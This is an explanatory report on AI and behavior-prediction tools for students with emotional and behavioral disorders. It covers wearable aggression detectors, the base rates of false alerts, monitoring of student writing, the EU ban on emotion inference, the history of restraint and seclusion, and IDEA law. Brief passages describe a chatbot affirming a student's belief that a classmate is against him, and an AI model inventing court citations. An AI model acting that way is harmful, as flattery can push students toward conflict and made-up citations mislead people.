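The nearest test in real classrooms is *Prediction of Challenging Behaviors Associated with Profound Autism in a Classroom Setting* (Kartha, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Nine male students aged 10 to 21, all in a residential program, wore sensors for about 111 hours of lessons. The model scored 0.78 for predictions ten minutes ahead. It flagged 55% of the moments that preceded challenging behavior, and 31% of its alerts were correct.

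But "challenging behavior" here mostly meant repetitive movements such as jumping, which accounted for over 1,200 events, compared with about 100 for aggression. When the researchers used the model to predict which kind of behavior was coming, it recognized aggression 2% of the time. Its score was almost the same for detecting behavior as it happened (0.79) and predicting it ten minutes ahead, so it may partly have been detecting restless days. It also failed on data from another group who wore a different sensor.

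*Feasibility of Digital Augmentation of Parent-Child Interaction Therapy* (Romanowicz, Saliba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at the Mayo Clinic with children whose diagnoses were closer to EBD. All 50 children, aged 3 to 7, had serious behavior problems, and just over half had ADHD. In weekly therapy, their parents were learning to handle outbursts. In one group, a phone also alerted the parent when the child's average heart rate over ten minutes was between 105 and 129 beats a minute. The range came from an earlier pilot with ten hospitalized children. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Devices in Pediatric Clinical Care* (2025) reports that in this pilot, a rate above 129 more often meant that the child was playing.

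Tantrums lasted 10 minutes on average in the alert group and 22 minutes in the other group. This is the most encouraging result in the field because it concerns what happened to children, not just how well a model ranked moments by risk. But parents timed the tantrums themselves, and those who got alerts logged more of them, about 20 per child compared with 16. If the alerts led parents to record brief upsets they would otherwise have ignored, the average would fall even if no child calmed down sooner. Scores on a standard behavior questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. The alert range also overlaps with a healthy young child's normal waking heart rate, so some of the benefit may have come from reminding parents to pay attention to their child, regardless of what the watch measured.

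Prediction is harder in classrooms than in hospital wards. Hospitals admitted many of these patients because of aggression, and researchers recorded about 13 episodes an hour, although a few patients accounted for many of them. A teacher with 25 students can't log every incident for the software to learn from. Heart rate also rises when students run in gym class. Some students won't wear the device, and 8 of the 86 patients Imbiriba and colleagues enrolled couldn't tolerate it even with help. A student who calmly threatens people to get what they want may show no physical warning signs.

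Sam's timetable may predict his threats better than his pulse does, since his FBA already found that they follow long writing tasks. A wristband is worth having only if it gives his aide information that the aide couldn't get from seeing an essay scheduled for 10:15.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose that 2% of a student's time windows come just before aggression, and that a detector has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 80% of those windows, and 80% specificity, so it leaves 80% of the others unflagged. Out of 1,000 windows, 20 precede aggression, and the detector flags 16 of them. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other 980, or 196. Of the 212 alerts, 16 are correct, or about 7.5%.

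In general, if *p* is the share of windows that precede aggression:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The same detector performs very differently as *p* changes.

| Windows that precede aggression | True alerts per 1,000 windows | False alerts per 1,000 windows | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
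| 2% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| 0.5% | 4 | 199 | 2% |

The last row fits a student who becomes aggressive three times in a 30-hour school week, if each window lasts three minutes. His aide would get about 24 false alerts a day. At the 2% rate, the detector would need a specificity of about 98.4% for half its alerts to be correct while still catching 80% of episodes.

These examples make favorable assumptions about the technology. A detector with an AUC of 0.80 typically has about 72% sensitivity and 72% specificity, and at the 2% rate only 5% of its alerts would be correct. A school could set a higher threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more real episodes.

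### When the alert causes the outburst

Kartha and colleagues argue that many false alarms may be acceptable, because a missed episode can lead to an injury while a false alert only distracts a teacher. They also warn that teachers may start to ignore the alerts. Their argument is reasonable if the teacher's response is mild, such as quietly offering a drink of water, but much weaker if the student reacts badly to being watched.

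Suppose Sam is working calmly when software sends an alert about him to his aide's phone. She walks over, stands beside his desk and asks if he is all right. Two classmates turn to look. Sam tells her to back off, and when she stays, he shoves the desk. She records an aggressive incident three minutes after the alert, and the software counts its prediction as correct. If she had expected violence, the false alert could have led her to restrain him.

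If an adult's approach provokes an incident after 10% of the 196 false alerts, that adds about 20 incidents, more than the 16 that the detector correctly predicted, and raises the share of alerts that seem right from 7.5% to 17%. Staff responses can also make the detector look less accurate than it is, because an aide who calms Sam after a true alert makes that alert look false. A school therefore can't judge such a system from its alert log. It would have to run the software silently for a while, so that nobody acts on the alerts, and compare the predictions with what happened.

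It would be better to send the alert to the student, as the Vanderbilt researchers suggest. A private vibration could remind Sam to ask for a break without bringing an adult to his desk, and a false alarm would do him little harm. It would also give him some control over a device otherwise used to monitor him. But the team says its equipment is not ready for use outside the clinic.

### Monitoring what students type

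Many schools already use a form of prediction, software such as Gaggle that scans students' school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. At Gaggle, human reviewers check flagged material before the company alerts the school. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 44% of teachers at schools with monitoring software knew of a student whom police had contacted because of an alert.

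Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press reported in August 2025 on the results of monitoring students with software such as Gaggle. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalization under a state mental health law. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in a school chat, and she was strip-searched and spent a night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

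Patterson has a point, since the software did not call the police. But a company that sells schools alerts about violence can expect some of them to respond this way. The software has also helped in some cases. Staff told RAND researchers in 2023 that alerts had identified suicidal students they would otherwise have missed, and monitoring software caught Emma's "Funeral" document. But RAND found little evidence on how accurate the products are or whether they reduce harm overall.

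None of these figures covers students with EBD separately. These students probably set off more alerts than their classmates, because many of them swear, threaten people or write about feeling hopeless, and a counselor may have asked them to put those feelings in writing. A student with a discipline record is also less likely to be believed when he says he was joking. The software can add its own bias. Ben Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) found that language models rated sentences as more negative or toxic because they mentioned a disability, with some of the strongest effects for mental illness.

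### Europe's ban on emotion inference in schools

The European Union has gone furthest in restricting this technology. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, but not this ban.

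Under the Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, the exceptions are narrow. Safety means protecting life and health, and a school can't use the medical exception to screen students generally for depression or burnout. A camera that rates how interested a class looks is therefore illegal. A wristband that predicts aggression is a harder case because the vendor could argue that it forecasts behavior rather than emotion, or that it keeps people safe. To rely on the safety exception, the school would need to show that the device was necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work, which is difficult when most alerts are wrong.

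Text analysis mostly falls outside the ban. The guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, meaning data from a person's body or behavior, such as a face, voice or heartbeat. The ban therefore allows a chatbot to infer that Sam is angry when he types "I hate everyone here", but not from the rhythm of his typing or from his tone of voice if he says the words aloud. The article itself doesn't mention biometric data, and the guidelines don't bind courts, so a judge could still read the ban more broadly.

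Britain has no equivalent ban, although its data protection regulator warned organizations in 2022 that emotion-analysis technology was immature and could discriminate. The United States has no federal ban either, but Nevada limits schools' use of sentiment analysis and risk scores.

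## What does the history of restraint and seclusion show about new ways to manage behavior?

A false alert does the most harm when it leads an adult to restrain a student who was never dangerous. Schools restrained and secluded students long before they had AI, and that history shows what can happen when a method meant for emergencies spreads to ordinary classrooms.

Most of this evidence covers students with all kinds of disabilities. Federal counts separate students by race, sex and whether they receive services under IDEA, but not by disability category. NPR (2014) reported that schools mostly used restraint and seclusion on students with disabilities, usually those who had autism or were labeled emotionally disturbed.

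### Deaths, advice and no federal law

In May 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported hundreds of alleged cases of abuse through restraint or seclusion, including at least 20 deaths. It looked closely at ten cases that had led to a conviction, a finding of liability or a large settlement. In one, a 14-year-old Texas boy with post-traumatic stress disorder would not stay in his seat. His teacher, who outweighed him by about 100 pounds, put him face down on the floor and lay on top of him, and the boy died. In several of the ten cases, the child had not been physically aggressive. Because the GAO selected these cases, they can't show how common such cases are.

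The Education Department followed in May 2012 with 15 principles for schools. Several would apply to almost any behavior tool:

- Use restraint or seclusion only when a student's behavior poses an imminent danger of serious physical harm and other measures don't work, and stop once the danger has passed.
- Never use either as punishment or for the convenience of staff.
- Treat repeated use as a reason to review the student's plan.
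- Tell parents about each incident as soon as possible.
- Record each incident in writing.

No school had to follow the principles. Federal law still does not specifically prohibit restraint or seclusion in schools, although either can be unlawful disability discrimination in some circumstances, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *The Use of Restraint and Seclusion on Children with Disabilities* (2020). NPR noted that nursing homes and state hospitals that received federal money already faced legal limits on restraint.

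State rules on seclusion vary. Georgia banned seclusion in its public schools in 2010, six years after 13-year-old Jonathan King died by suicide in a seclusion room at a public school for students with emotional and behavioral problems. Other states allow seclusion in emergencies. States also count incidents differently. The Connecticut State Department of Education counts every incident, however short, and advises against comparing its figures with those of other states.

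Congress has considered national rules on restraint and seclusion since 2009. The House passed a bill in March 2010 by 262 votes to 153, but the Senate never voted on it. The current version, the Keeping All Students Safe Act, would ban seclusion, mechanical restraint, chemical restraint and any hold that restricts breathing. It has sponsors from both parties and would allow physical restraint only under an imminent threat of physical harm, according to the National Down Syndrome Society's *Keeping All Students Safe Act (KASSA)*. States would also have to report how many restraints caused injury or death and how many involved untrained staff, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Keeping All Students Safe Act of 2025* (2025). Members introduced the bill in both chambers on December 11, 2025, and LegiScan's *Keeping All Students Safe Act* (2025) shows no action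 in the House since its referral to committee that day. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

### Why many staff want to keep restraint

Dan Domenech, who led the national association of school superintendents, told NPR in 2014 that staff should use restraint and seclusion "sparingly" but sometimes need them. His examples were a child clawing at his own eyes, banging his head against a wall, or attacking another child or a teacher. An aide has seconds to act in these cases, and a student who keeps hitting a classmate can cause a serious injury before a calmer method works.

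The argument is strong for emergencies like these, and the 2012 principles accept it, but it is a weaker defense of how schools use restraint in practice. The Council for Exceptional Children, a professional association for special educators, has observed that staff often use restraint for behavior that is disruptive but not dangerous, or to make students comply. It adds that the adults who start a restraint also appear to get hurt often. Community Living Ontario's *The Ontario Ministry of Education needs a policy* (2026) quotes both points.

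Sudden bans can also cause problems. In November 2019, Illinois banned seclusion and face-down restraint by emergency rule. About two weeks later, it temporarily allowed face-down restraint again because some schools said they could not keep certain students safe without it. A school that takes away a method staff rely on, whether a hold or a piece of software, needs to train them in another one first. Domenech said schools wanted to do more prevention but had struggled to pay for training since Congress ended a federal grant program in 2009.

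### What the federal counts show

The Education Department began collecting data on restraint and seclusion in 2009–10. NPR and ProPublica analyzed the figures for 2011–12 and found at least 267,000 uses (163,000 restraints and 104,000 seclusions). In later summaries, the department counted students rather than uses, starting with about 100,000 students in 2013–14.

| School year | Students restrained or secluded | IDEA share of students physically restrained | IDEA share of students secluded |
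|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | about 122,000 | 71% | 66% |
| 2017–18 | 101,990 | 80% | 77% |
| 2020–21 | about 52,800 | 81% | 75% |
| 2021–22 | about 105,700 | 76% | 68% |

Of the 101,990 students whom staff restrained or secluded in 2017–18, 79,676 received services under IDEA, although IDEA students made up only 13% of enrollment. Staff restrained or secluded about 12 in every 1,000 IDEA students, compared with 0.5 in every 1,000 other students. The true numbers may be lower, because the total counts students twice if staff both restrained and secluded them.

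The table is a poor guide to trends. The low figure for 2020–21 comes from a year when the pandemic kept many students at home. Errors in the reports are a bigger problem. In 2020, GAO's *K-12 Education* reported that the department's checks on these data are "largely ineffective or do not exist". In 2015–16, 70% of districts reported no incidents, but the rule for questioning reports of zero applied to fewer than 100 large districts. No rule questioned very high numbers, and one district reported an average of 71 restraints per student in a year. School officials also disagreed about whether a student with a teacher in the room was "alone" and therefore secluded.

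The department has since fixed much of this. Every district that reports zero must now confirm it, though a district can still confirm a zero that is wrong. The system also flags unusually low or high rates. The department revised its definitions for the 2021–22 and 2023–24 collections as well. Seclusion now includes involuntary confinement with an adult present, and it covers a student who believes he can't leave or has been told by staff that he can't. This definition is broader than the usual one, which is another reason not to compare 2021–22 with earlier years. When GAO last updated its account, the department had still not finished studying why schools underreport.

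The U.S. Department of Education released the newest data, for 2023–24, months late in 2026. According to Stone's *Ed. Dept. Releases Data on Schools' Racial Disparities Months Late* (2026), the department published no report of the main findings, so its latest national summary is still the one for 2021–22. The department's *Supporting Statement A* (2025) proposes collecting data on restraint and seclusion in facilities that school districts don't run. This would help show what happens to students with EBD, since districts place some of them in separate private schools.

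### The August 2026 letter on discipline

On August 18, 2026, Kimberly Richey, head of the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights, sent schools a 20-page letter on race and discipline. A month earlier, the department had removed rules on disparate impact, under which a policy could break civil rights law by affecting one racial group more heavily, even unintentionally. Richey's letter goes further by treating a school as discriminating if it evaluates the racial outcomes of its discipline policies and makes decisions because of them. Walsh (2026) explains in *Education Department Tells Schools Race Can’t Factor Into Student Discipline* that the letter isn't law but tells schools how the department intends to enforce the law.

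Richey argues that earlier policy led schools to ignore or hide misconduct to balance their numbers, which left classrooms less safe. Carolyn Gorman of the conservative Manhattan Institute told Walsh that students find it harder to understand the consequences of their behavior when discipline depends on anything other than that behavior. Critics answer that a school can't find unfair treatment if it is afraid to look for it. Catherine Lhamon, who ran the same office under Presidents Obama and Biden, told NPR's *When is suspending students discrimination?* (2026) that disparities would become invisible to everyone but the students they hurt.

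Both sides raise valid concerns about incentives. Schools can lower their suspension rates by tolerating violence or not recording suspensions, and fear of a federal investigation can lead them to stop examining their data. The department announced investigations of two districts along with the letter. The superintendent of one, Fayetteville, Arkansas, said he learned of the investigation about two hours before the public announcement.

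The letter does not change disability law. *Department of Education Discipline Guidance Will Harm Disabled Students of Color* (2026), from the disability rights legal group DREDF, notes that IDEA still requires states to identify and address significant racial disparities in the discipline of students with disabilities. A district may therefore have to supply racial data under one law while worrying about whether its use of the data complies with another.

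### Fewer federal investigations

Parents who believe that a school restrained their child unlawfully can complain to the Office for Civil Rights for free. In March 2025, the Department of Education sent layoff notices to 299 of the office's roughly 575 staff and closed seven of its 12 regional offices, according to GAO's *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights* (2026). From then until late September, the office received 9,269 complaints and opened 635 investigations. It dismissed about 90% of the complaints it resolved, a share that was already 81% in 2019–20. The department withdrew the layoffs in January 2026, and its officials told GAO that the office had kept up with its work. But GAO calculated that the caseload was growing by about 98 cases a week in the summer of 2025.

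Restraint cases seem to have stalled. *Justice Denied* (2026), a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, counted 172 pending cases about restraint or seclusion in January 2025. None ended that year in a resolution agreement, a binding commitment by the school to fix a problem. The report is partisan and doesn't show how many cases ended in another way, such as mediation. Sources also differ on the total number of agreements across all subjects. It fell from 507 in 2024 to 112 in 2025 according to the report, and from 518 to 177 according to K-12 Dive, which used a department database. Either way, the drop was about two-thirds or more.

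The slowdown continued into 2026. *Trump's Education Department Scaled Back Investigations Into Discrimination and Sexual Assault* (Smith Richards and Cohen, 2026) used records that ProPublica sued to obtain, and found that the office opened about 100 investigations a month from January 2025 through July 2026, compared with 310 a month in 2024. Some families may be turning to their states instead. *Special education state complaints jump nearly 50%* (Arundel, 2026) reports that written special education complaints in 31 states rose from 7,907 to 11,523 in a year, and that two professional associations suggested the federal cuts might be one cause. A district that introduces an AI tool now should not count on federal investigators to find its mistakes.

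### Emergency measures become routine

In 2019, reporters from the Chicago Tribune and ProPublica examined records of more than 20,000 seclusions in Illinois, where the law allowed schools to isolate students only for safety. About 12,000 records had enough detail to show what led to the seclusion. In more than a third of these, staff noted no safety reason. They had isolated children for refusing classwork, swearing or spilling milk.

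Reinforcement helps explain how this happens, because it works on adults too. If an aide shuts Sam in a room when he threatens people, the classroom goes quiet at once, which makes her more likely to do it again. Seclusion also gets Sam out of his essay, just as a trip to the office does, so Sam and the aide reinforce each other's behavior.

The same could happen if staff give Sam a calming chatbot on a tablet whenever he has an outburst. The room goes quiet and nobody gets hurt, but by November he may be spending every writing lesson in the corridor with the tablet. This could happen even faster than with seclusion, because handing over a tablet feels kind and takes no physical strength.

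But the comparison is poor for a tutor or writing aid that the school wants students to use every day. The physical risk also differs, because a face-down hold can kill a child within minutes, while a chatbot's worst effects usually take weeks or months to build up. As a simple safeguard, Sam's behavior intervention plan (BIP) could state when staff may offer the tablet and for how long, and require a review of the plan if they use it more than, say, three times in a week.

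### Incidents go unreported

Fairfax County, Virginia, one of the country's largest school districts, told the federal government for years that it had no cases of restraint or seclusion. In 2019, the Washington radio station WAMU revealed that there had been hundreds. Honest reporting can make a school look worse than its neighbors, so a rising count isn't always bad news. Wisconsin schools reported 6,222 seclusions in 2023–24, up 15.3% in a year, according to WisPolitics. The increase could reflect more seclusion, better records or both.

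AI incidents are even harder to define. Most people would call pinning a student to the floor an incident, but they might disagree about a chatbot telling Sam he is right that a classmate is out to get him. If Sam hits the classmate an hour later, the school will record a fight and probably never connect it with the conversation.

One advantage of software is that it can save every message automatically, while a restraint is recorded only if somebody writes it down. But the vendor may hold the log, and the log can't show what Sam did after he closed the laptop. To spot a pattern, someone has to compare the log with the written restraint records.

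### Parents learn late

Courtney Christians, a mother in rural Minnesota, discovered in November 2012 that her eight-year-old autistic son had been handcuffed to a chair at school four times, with his limbs bound and a cloth tied over his face. In a 2023 survey quoted by Community Living Ontario, a Canadian parent said they learned that the school had a padded room only when they arrived and found their child in it. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, reports that younger children and those with intellectual disabilities may be especially vulnerable because some can't easily tell their families what happened.

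Emma's parents also learned late how she was using AI on her school laptop, but for a different reason. Staff who restrain a student can call home that afternoon, but there may be no adult who knows that a student confided in a chatbot at midnight. A rule that staff must notify parents therefore has no effect until somebody at the school finds out.

Parents should hear about every restraint, but sending them every chat message could endanger a student who is afraid of someone at home. A school could instead tell families what a tool does before their child starts using it. It could then contact them the same day when an alert or conversation leads an adult to step in, unless that would put the student at risk.

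### The burden falls unevenly

Besides the large gap by disability, the federal figures for 2017–18 show differences by race and sex among IDEA students.

| Group | Share of IDEA students | Share of those physically restrained | Share of those mechanically restrained | Share of those secluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 26% | 34% | 22% |
| White | 48% | 52% | 33% | 60% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 14% | 28% | 9% |

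Black students were overrepresented in every column, most of all for handcuffs, straps and other devices. White students were overrepresented among those secluded, which may partly reflect where they live and how their states use and count seclusion. According to Disability Scoop's *Schools Fail To Curtail Restraint, Seclusion Of Students With Disabilities*, boys made up 83% of the IDEA students whom staff physically restrained, but only about two-thirds of IDEA students overall. These figures don't show how much of each gap comes from students' behavior and how much from the way adults responded to it.

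If a developer trains an AI tool to predict aggression from past restraint records, the tool learns which students staff restrained, and some of those students were not dangerous. Its predictions may then lead staff to watch the same students more closely and record more incidents. A district can look for this problem by comparing false alerts across racial groups. The comparison tests the tool's accuracy rather than balancing punishments, but some districts may still hesitate to run it after Richey's letter.

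The comparison doesn't fit every tool. Unlike restraint, chatbots are something many students choose, and some may benefit from them. A school that kept students with EBD away from a useful AI tutor because of their records would also be treating them unfairly. The students at risk may differ too. PBS Wisconsin reports that almost 90% of Wisconsin's seclusions in 2023–24 involved elementary school students, while the best survey of AI use covers high schools. The dangers may also differ for girls and boys. The classroom study of aggression prediction by Kartha and colleagues included only male students, and software built on boys' outbursts could easily miss a girl who is quietly planning to hurt herself.

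## What does special education law require when AI becomes part of a student's program?

IDEA has no separate rules for AI. If Sam's team writes a chatbot into his individualized education program (IEP), the school district must provide it, just as it would an aide or a counselor. The same duties on progress, research, staffing and notice apply. Those duties are settled law, but how they apply to AI is mostly inference, because no published court ruling or hearing decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have decided whether an AI tool in an IEP or behavior intervention plan (BIP) was lawful. Families and districts resolve many disputes privately, so some disputes over AI may have left no public record.

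In NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026), the legal scholar Perry Zirkel describes *Wilkes v. Canyons School*, a Utah case from May 2026, as the "initial appearance of AI" in special education litigation. The decision has no bearing on the use of AI with students. The parents' attorney had relied on court cases that an AI model made up, and the judge ordered the attorney to pay the district $7,000.

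### Official guidance

Blad (2025) reported that a "dearth of official guidance" had left most legal questions about AI and IEPs unanswered, and federal officials have done little to change that. *ED Offers Guidance on the Use of Federal Grants* (THE Journal, 2025) describes their July 22, 2025 letter, which explains how schools may spend federal grants on AI teaching materials, tutoring and career advice. None of those uses involves IEPs or student behavior.

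Some states have gone further by advising schools on using AI to develop IEPs. Douglas (2026), in *ISBE Letter to Administrators Artificial Intelligence and Individualized Education Programs*, reminded Illinois districts that their usual duties in developing IEPs still apply when they use AI. *Ohio’s AI in Education Strategy*, from the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, accepts AI for drafting goals and organizing behavior data, but leaves final decisions to the IEP team and says schools should tell families when they use AI. Wisconsin officials Kilmurray, Merth-Johnson and colleagues, in *AI And Writing IEPs*, likewise describe AI as support for educators, not a replacement. This advice is mainly about staff paperwork, so it is little help to a team deciding whether Sam should ask for breaks through a chatbot.

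Districts may also be unsure which federal office to ask. In a letter on June 16, 2026, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) announced that its special education office would partner with the Department of Health and Human Services, and its civil rights office with the Department of Justice. The department wrote that no partnership can alter the offices' legal responsibilities or anyone's rights. A July briefing left disability advocates unconvinced, according to NPR's *In private call, Education Dept. tried, but failed, to reassure disability advocates* (2026).

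### Enough progress for this student

IDEA's central requirement is a free appropriate public education. The leading case on what "appropriate" means concerned Endrew F., an autistic boy in Colorado who screamed in class, climbed over furniture and sometimes ran away from school. His parents moved him to a private school, where he improved under a new behavior plan, and they asked the district to pay.

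The lower court had ruled for the district because it read IDEA as requiring only a benefit "merely more than de minimis", or barely above trivial. In 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard. An IEP must be "reasonably calculated" to enable progress "appropriate in light of the child's circumstances". Training material from the Missouri Administrative Hearing Commission (2026) describes this as a middle position, in which a school owes a student more than a program with no enforceable standard but doesn't have to bring out the student's full potential.

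Most importantly for an AI tool, calm behavior alone may not be enough. Suppose a chatbot writes Sam's essays and his threats stop. If his IEP has a writing goal and he still can't write a paragraph, the program is failing at part of its purpose. The official text in eCFR requires the IEP to describe how staff will measure progress toward each goal, so it would make sense to record how much the chatbot helped with each piece of writing and to collect some samples written without it.

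Courts generally judge an IEP by what the team knew when it wrote the plan, so a tool that turns out badly doesn't by itself make the IEP unlawful. But the eCFR's *§ 300.324 Development, review, and revision of IEP* requires the team to review the plan at least once a year and revise it to address any lack of expected progress. A district that keeps using a chatbot for a second year after a student's writing has stalled is in a much weaker legal position than one that stopped after a two-month trial.

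Sam's team must consider whether he needs assistive technology, meaning equipment or software that helps a student with a disability do something he otherwise couldn't do well. The Education Department published guidance on this duty in January 2024, according to ACL's *Department of Education Releases Guidance To Increase Understanding of IDEA’s Assistive Technology* (2024). Sam has no right to the best AI product or the one his parents prefer. The district has to provide dictation software if he needs it to get his ideas down, but it probably doesn't have to look further if the school laptop already meets his needs. A California hearing officer ruled for a district on similar grounds, according to a summary in Parent Advocacy Portal's *District Wins*.

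The program must also be designed for the individual student. A Center for Democracy and Technology report, quoted in Government Technology's *AI Gains Ground in Special Ed, Raising Legal and Ethical Concerns*, concludes that an IEP pasted from an AI tool with very little information about the student "likely would not satisfy" this requirement. Districts could make the same mistake when they buy software. In *Deal v. Hamilton County Board of Education* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled against a Tennessee district that had decided against one kind of autism program before it met the family. By analogy, a district that buys one AI program and gives it to every student with emotional disturbance, regardless of what their parents say, risks a similar ruling.

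### Positive supports, backed by research where possible

The U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.324 (a)* requires the IEP team to "consider the use of positive behavioral interventions and supports, and other strategies" if a student's behavior interferes with their own or others' learning. Because the team is only required to consider these supports, it keeps a good deal of choice. Wisconsin DPI (2023) tells teams to focus on prevention, fit the supports to the student's strengths and needs, and write them into the IEP.

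Software that only warns staff about an outburst would be hard to count as a positive support, because it doesn't teach Sam anything or change the essay. The software could be part of a positive support if each alert led an aide to shorten the task or prompt him to ask for a break. A team that discussed only the alert system would probably not have met the regulation's requirement.

Services must also be "based on peer-reviewed research to the extent practicable". Congress added this clause in 2004 without defining it, and the Education Department declined to define "peer-reviewed research" when it wrote the regulations, as Special Education Law Blog's *The "M" word Resurfaces* (2007) notes. The department commented in 2006 that a service without such research does not automatically deny a student an appropriate education. Zirkel suggested in an early article that the clause could raise the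 standard schools must meet, after courts had mostly rejected other arguments for raising it. Courts have since given teams considerable discretion. In *Ridley School District v. M.R.* (2012), for example, a federal appeals court held that a school did not have to choose the program with the most research support.

So AI tools aren't unlawful just because almost no studies have tested them with students with EBD, but the lack of studies makes some uses harder to defend than others. Researchers have studied for decades how to teach students to ask for a break instead of acting out. If Sam's chatbot is just a convenient way to ask, the district can cite that research and needs to show only that the software delivers the method reliably. A chatbot that improvises counseling has no comparable research behind it, and a parent could fairly ask why the team didn't choose a method that has such research.

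### Qualified people and sound evaluations

Section 300.156 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires states to ensure that special education staff are "appropriately and adequately prepared and trained". Aides can help provide services if they have suitable training and supervision, but nothing in the rule allows software to take a qualified person's place. If Sam's IEP gives him 30 minutes of counseling a week from a school social worker, the district very likely can't deliver those minutes by chatbot, though it could use one for practice between sessions. Parents can't sue under IDEA just because one employee lacks the right qualifications, but they can complain to the state or argue that their child missed a service he was owed. Some states also restrict AI counseling directly, which a later section covers.

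Evaluations have stricter rules. Under section 300.304, a school must use "technically sound instruments" and can't rely on any single measure to decide whether a student has a disability or what the student's program should be. It must choose and give assessments without discriminating by race or culture, and use them only for purposes for which they are valid and reliable. Trained and knowledgeable staff must give the assessments.

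An emotion-sensing camera would be hard to justify under these requirements because such software often misreads individuals and can be racially biased. A school psychologist who included a camera's "anger score" in Sam's evaluation would have to explain why it was valid for a 12-year-old with EBD, and no published study would support her explanation. A program that counts how often Sam's incidents follow writing tasks is easier to justify because she can check the count against the original records.

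A school may also need parental consent before using software to identify the function of an individual student's behavior. The Education Department has long treated a functional behavioral assessment (FBA) of an individual student as an evaluation that requires consent. But in *D.S. v. Trumbull Board of Education* (2020), the federal appeals court covering New York, Connecticut and Vermont held that an FBA was not the kind of evaluation that entitles parents to a second opinion at public expense. The case did not involve consent, but it shows that courts don't always classify FBAs as the department does. A district that wants a student to wear a heart-rate sensor during an FBA would be wise to ask the parents for consent first.

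### What parents can refuse, and what they must be told

Federal rules, reprinted in Wrightslaw's *IDEA 2004 Regulations*, require a district to get a parent's informed consent before it provides special education for the first time. After that, federal law mostly requires notice rather than consent, although some states go further. Sam's mother therefore has no federal right to veto a single item in his IEP. If she objects to the chatbot, she can argue against it at the IEP meeting, ask for mediation or request a hearing. She can also withdraw her consent to special education in writing, but that would end all of Sam's special education services.

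Written notice matters more because a parent can't simply refuse a change. Under section 300.503, a district must write to parents a reasonable time before it starts or changes a student's evaluation, placement or services, or refuses a request to do so. The district must explain what it proposes and why, what other options it considered, and which assessments, records or reports it relied on. In a complaint about IEP amendments, the Oregon Department of Education found no violation of this rule because the district had given notice a reasonable time before proposing changes.

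Adding a chatbot to Sam's BIP as a way to request breaks almost certainly requires this notice, because it changes how he gets a service. If the team relied partly on a risk score when it decided to move him to another classroom, the notice should list the score among the reports the team used. A teacher who asks AI to fix the grammar in a draft probably doesn't have to give formal notice. The Center for Democracy and Technology recommends telling families in writing, ideally before the IEP meeting, if staff use AI at any point in developing the plan. That is good practice, but IDEA does not clearly require it.

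Parents also use AI in these disputes. *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?* (Arundel, 2026) reports that a federally funded center on special education disputes published a guide for parents in July 2026. After the *Wilkes* case, parents have good reason to check every legal citation from a chatbot.

### The discipline rules

IDEA limits how long a school can remove a student with a disability before it must ask why the student misbehaved. eCFR's *Discipline Procedures* sets these limits mainly by the number of school days.

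| Situation | What the school must do |
|---|---|
| Removals of up to 10 school days in total in a year | Provide services only if it does so for students without disabilities who are removed in the same way |
| Further short removals that don't form a pattern | Provide services, with staff and at least one of the student's teachers deciding how much |
| More than 10 days in a row, or a pattern of removals adding up to more than 10 | Notify the parents the same day, and hold a manifestation determination within 10 school days of the decision |
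| Weapons, illegal drugs or serious bodily injury | The same notice and review, but it may move the student for up to 45 school days whatever the review finds |

The manifestation determination is a review by the district, the parents and relevant members of the IEP team. They must answer two questions about the student's conduct:

- Was it "caused by, or had a direct and substantial relationship to, the child's disability"?
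- Was it "the direct result of the LEA's failure to implement the IEP"? (The LEA, or local educational agency, is usually the school district.)

If the answer to either is yes, the conduct counts as a manifestation. The student then returns to his previous placement unless his parents and the district agree otherwise or one of the 45-day exceptions applies. The school must also carry out an FBA if it hasn't already done one and put a BIP in place, or review the existing BIP and change it as needed. If both answers are no, the school can discipline him like any other student, but it must keep providing educational services and, "as appropriate", provide an FBA and behavioral help. Outside these situations, an FBA is usually one option among several. Teams must still use one, even before any crisis, if they decide the student needs it, according to the Center for Parent Information and Resources.

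Schools can reach the ten-day limit without noticing. In *Richmond City School Board v. V.B.*, an April 2026 federal case from Virginia, a school gave a kindergartner reported to have ADHD several one-day suspensions and had her parents pick her up early at least once a week. A hearing officer found that these removals had added up to a change of placement before the school suspended her for ten days, and the court deferred to that finding. But the court overturned the order for an independent evaluation because the district had a right to evaluate her first.

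A calming chatbot could create a similar problem. If Sam spends every writing lesson in the corridor with a tablet, his parents could argue that the school is removing him from class. In its 2006 commentary on the discipline rules, the U.S. Department of Education said that an in-school suspension doesn't count toward the ten days if the student can still take part in the general curriculum, receive his IEP services and be with nondisabled classmates as usual. Sam, alone in a corridor with a chatbot, would probably not meet at least the last condition. For the same reason, giving him an AI tutor at home would not stop a suspension from counting. From the 11th day, the tutor could be part of the services the school must provide, but it couldn't replace the behavioral help in his IEP.

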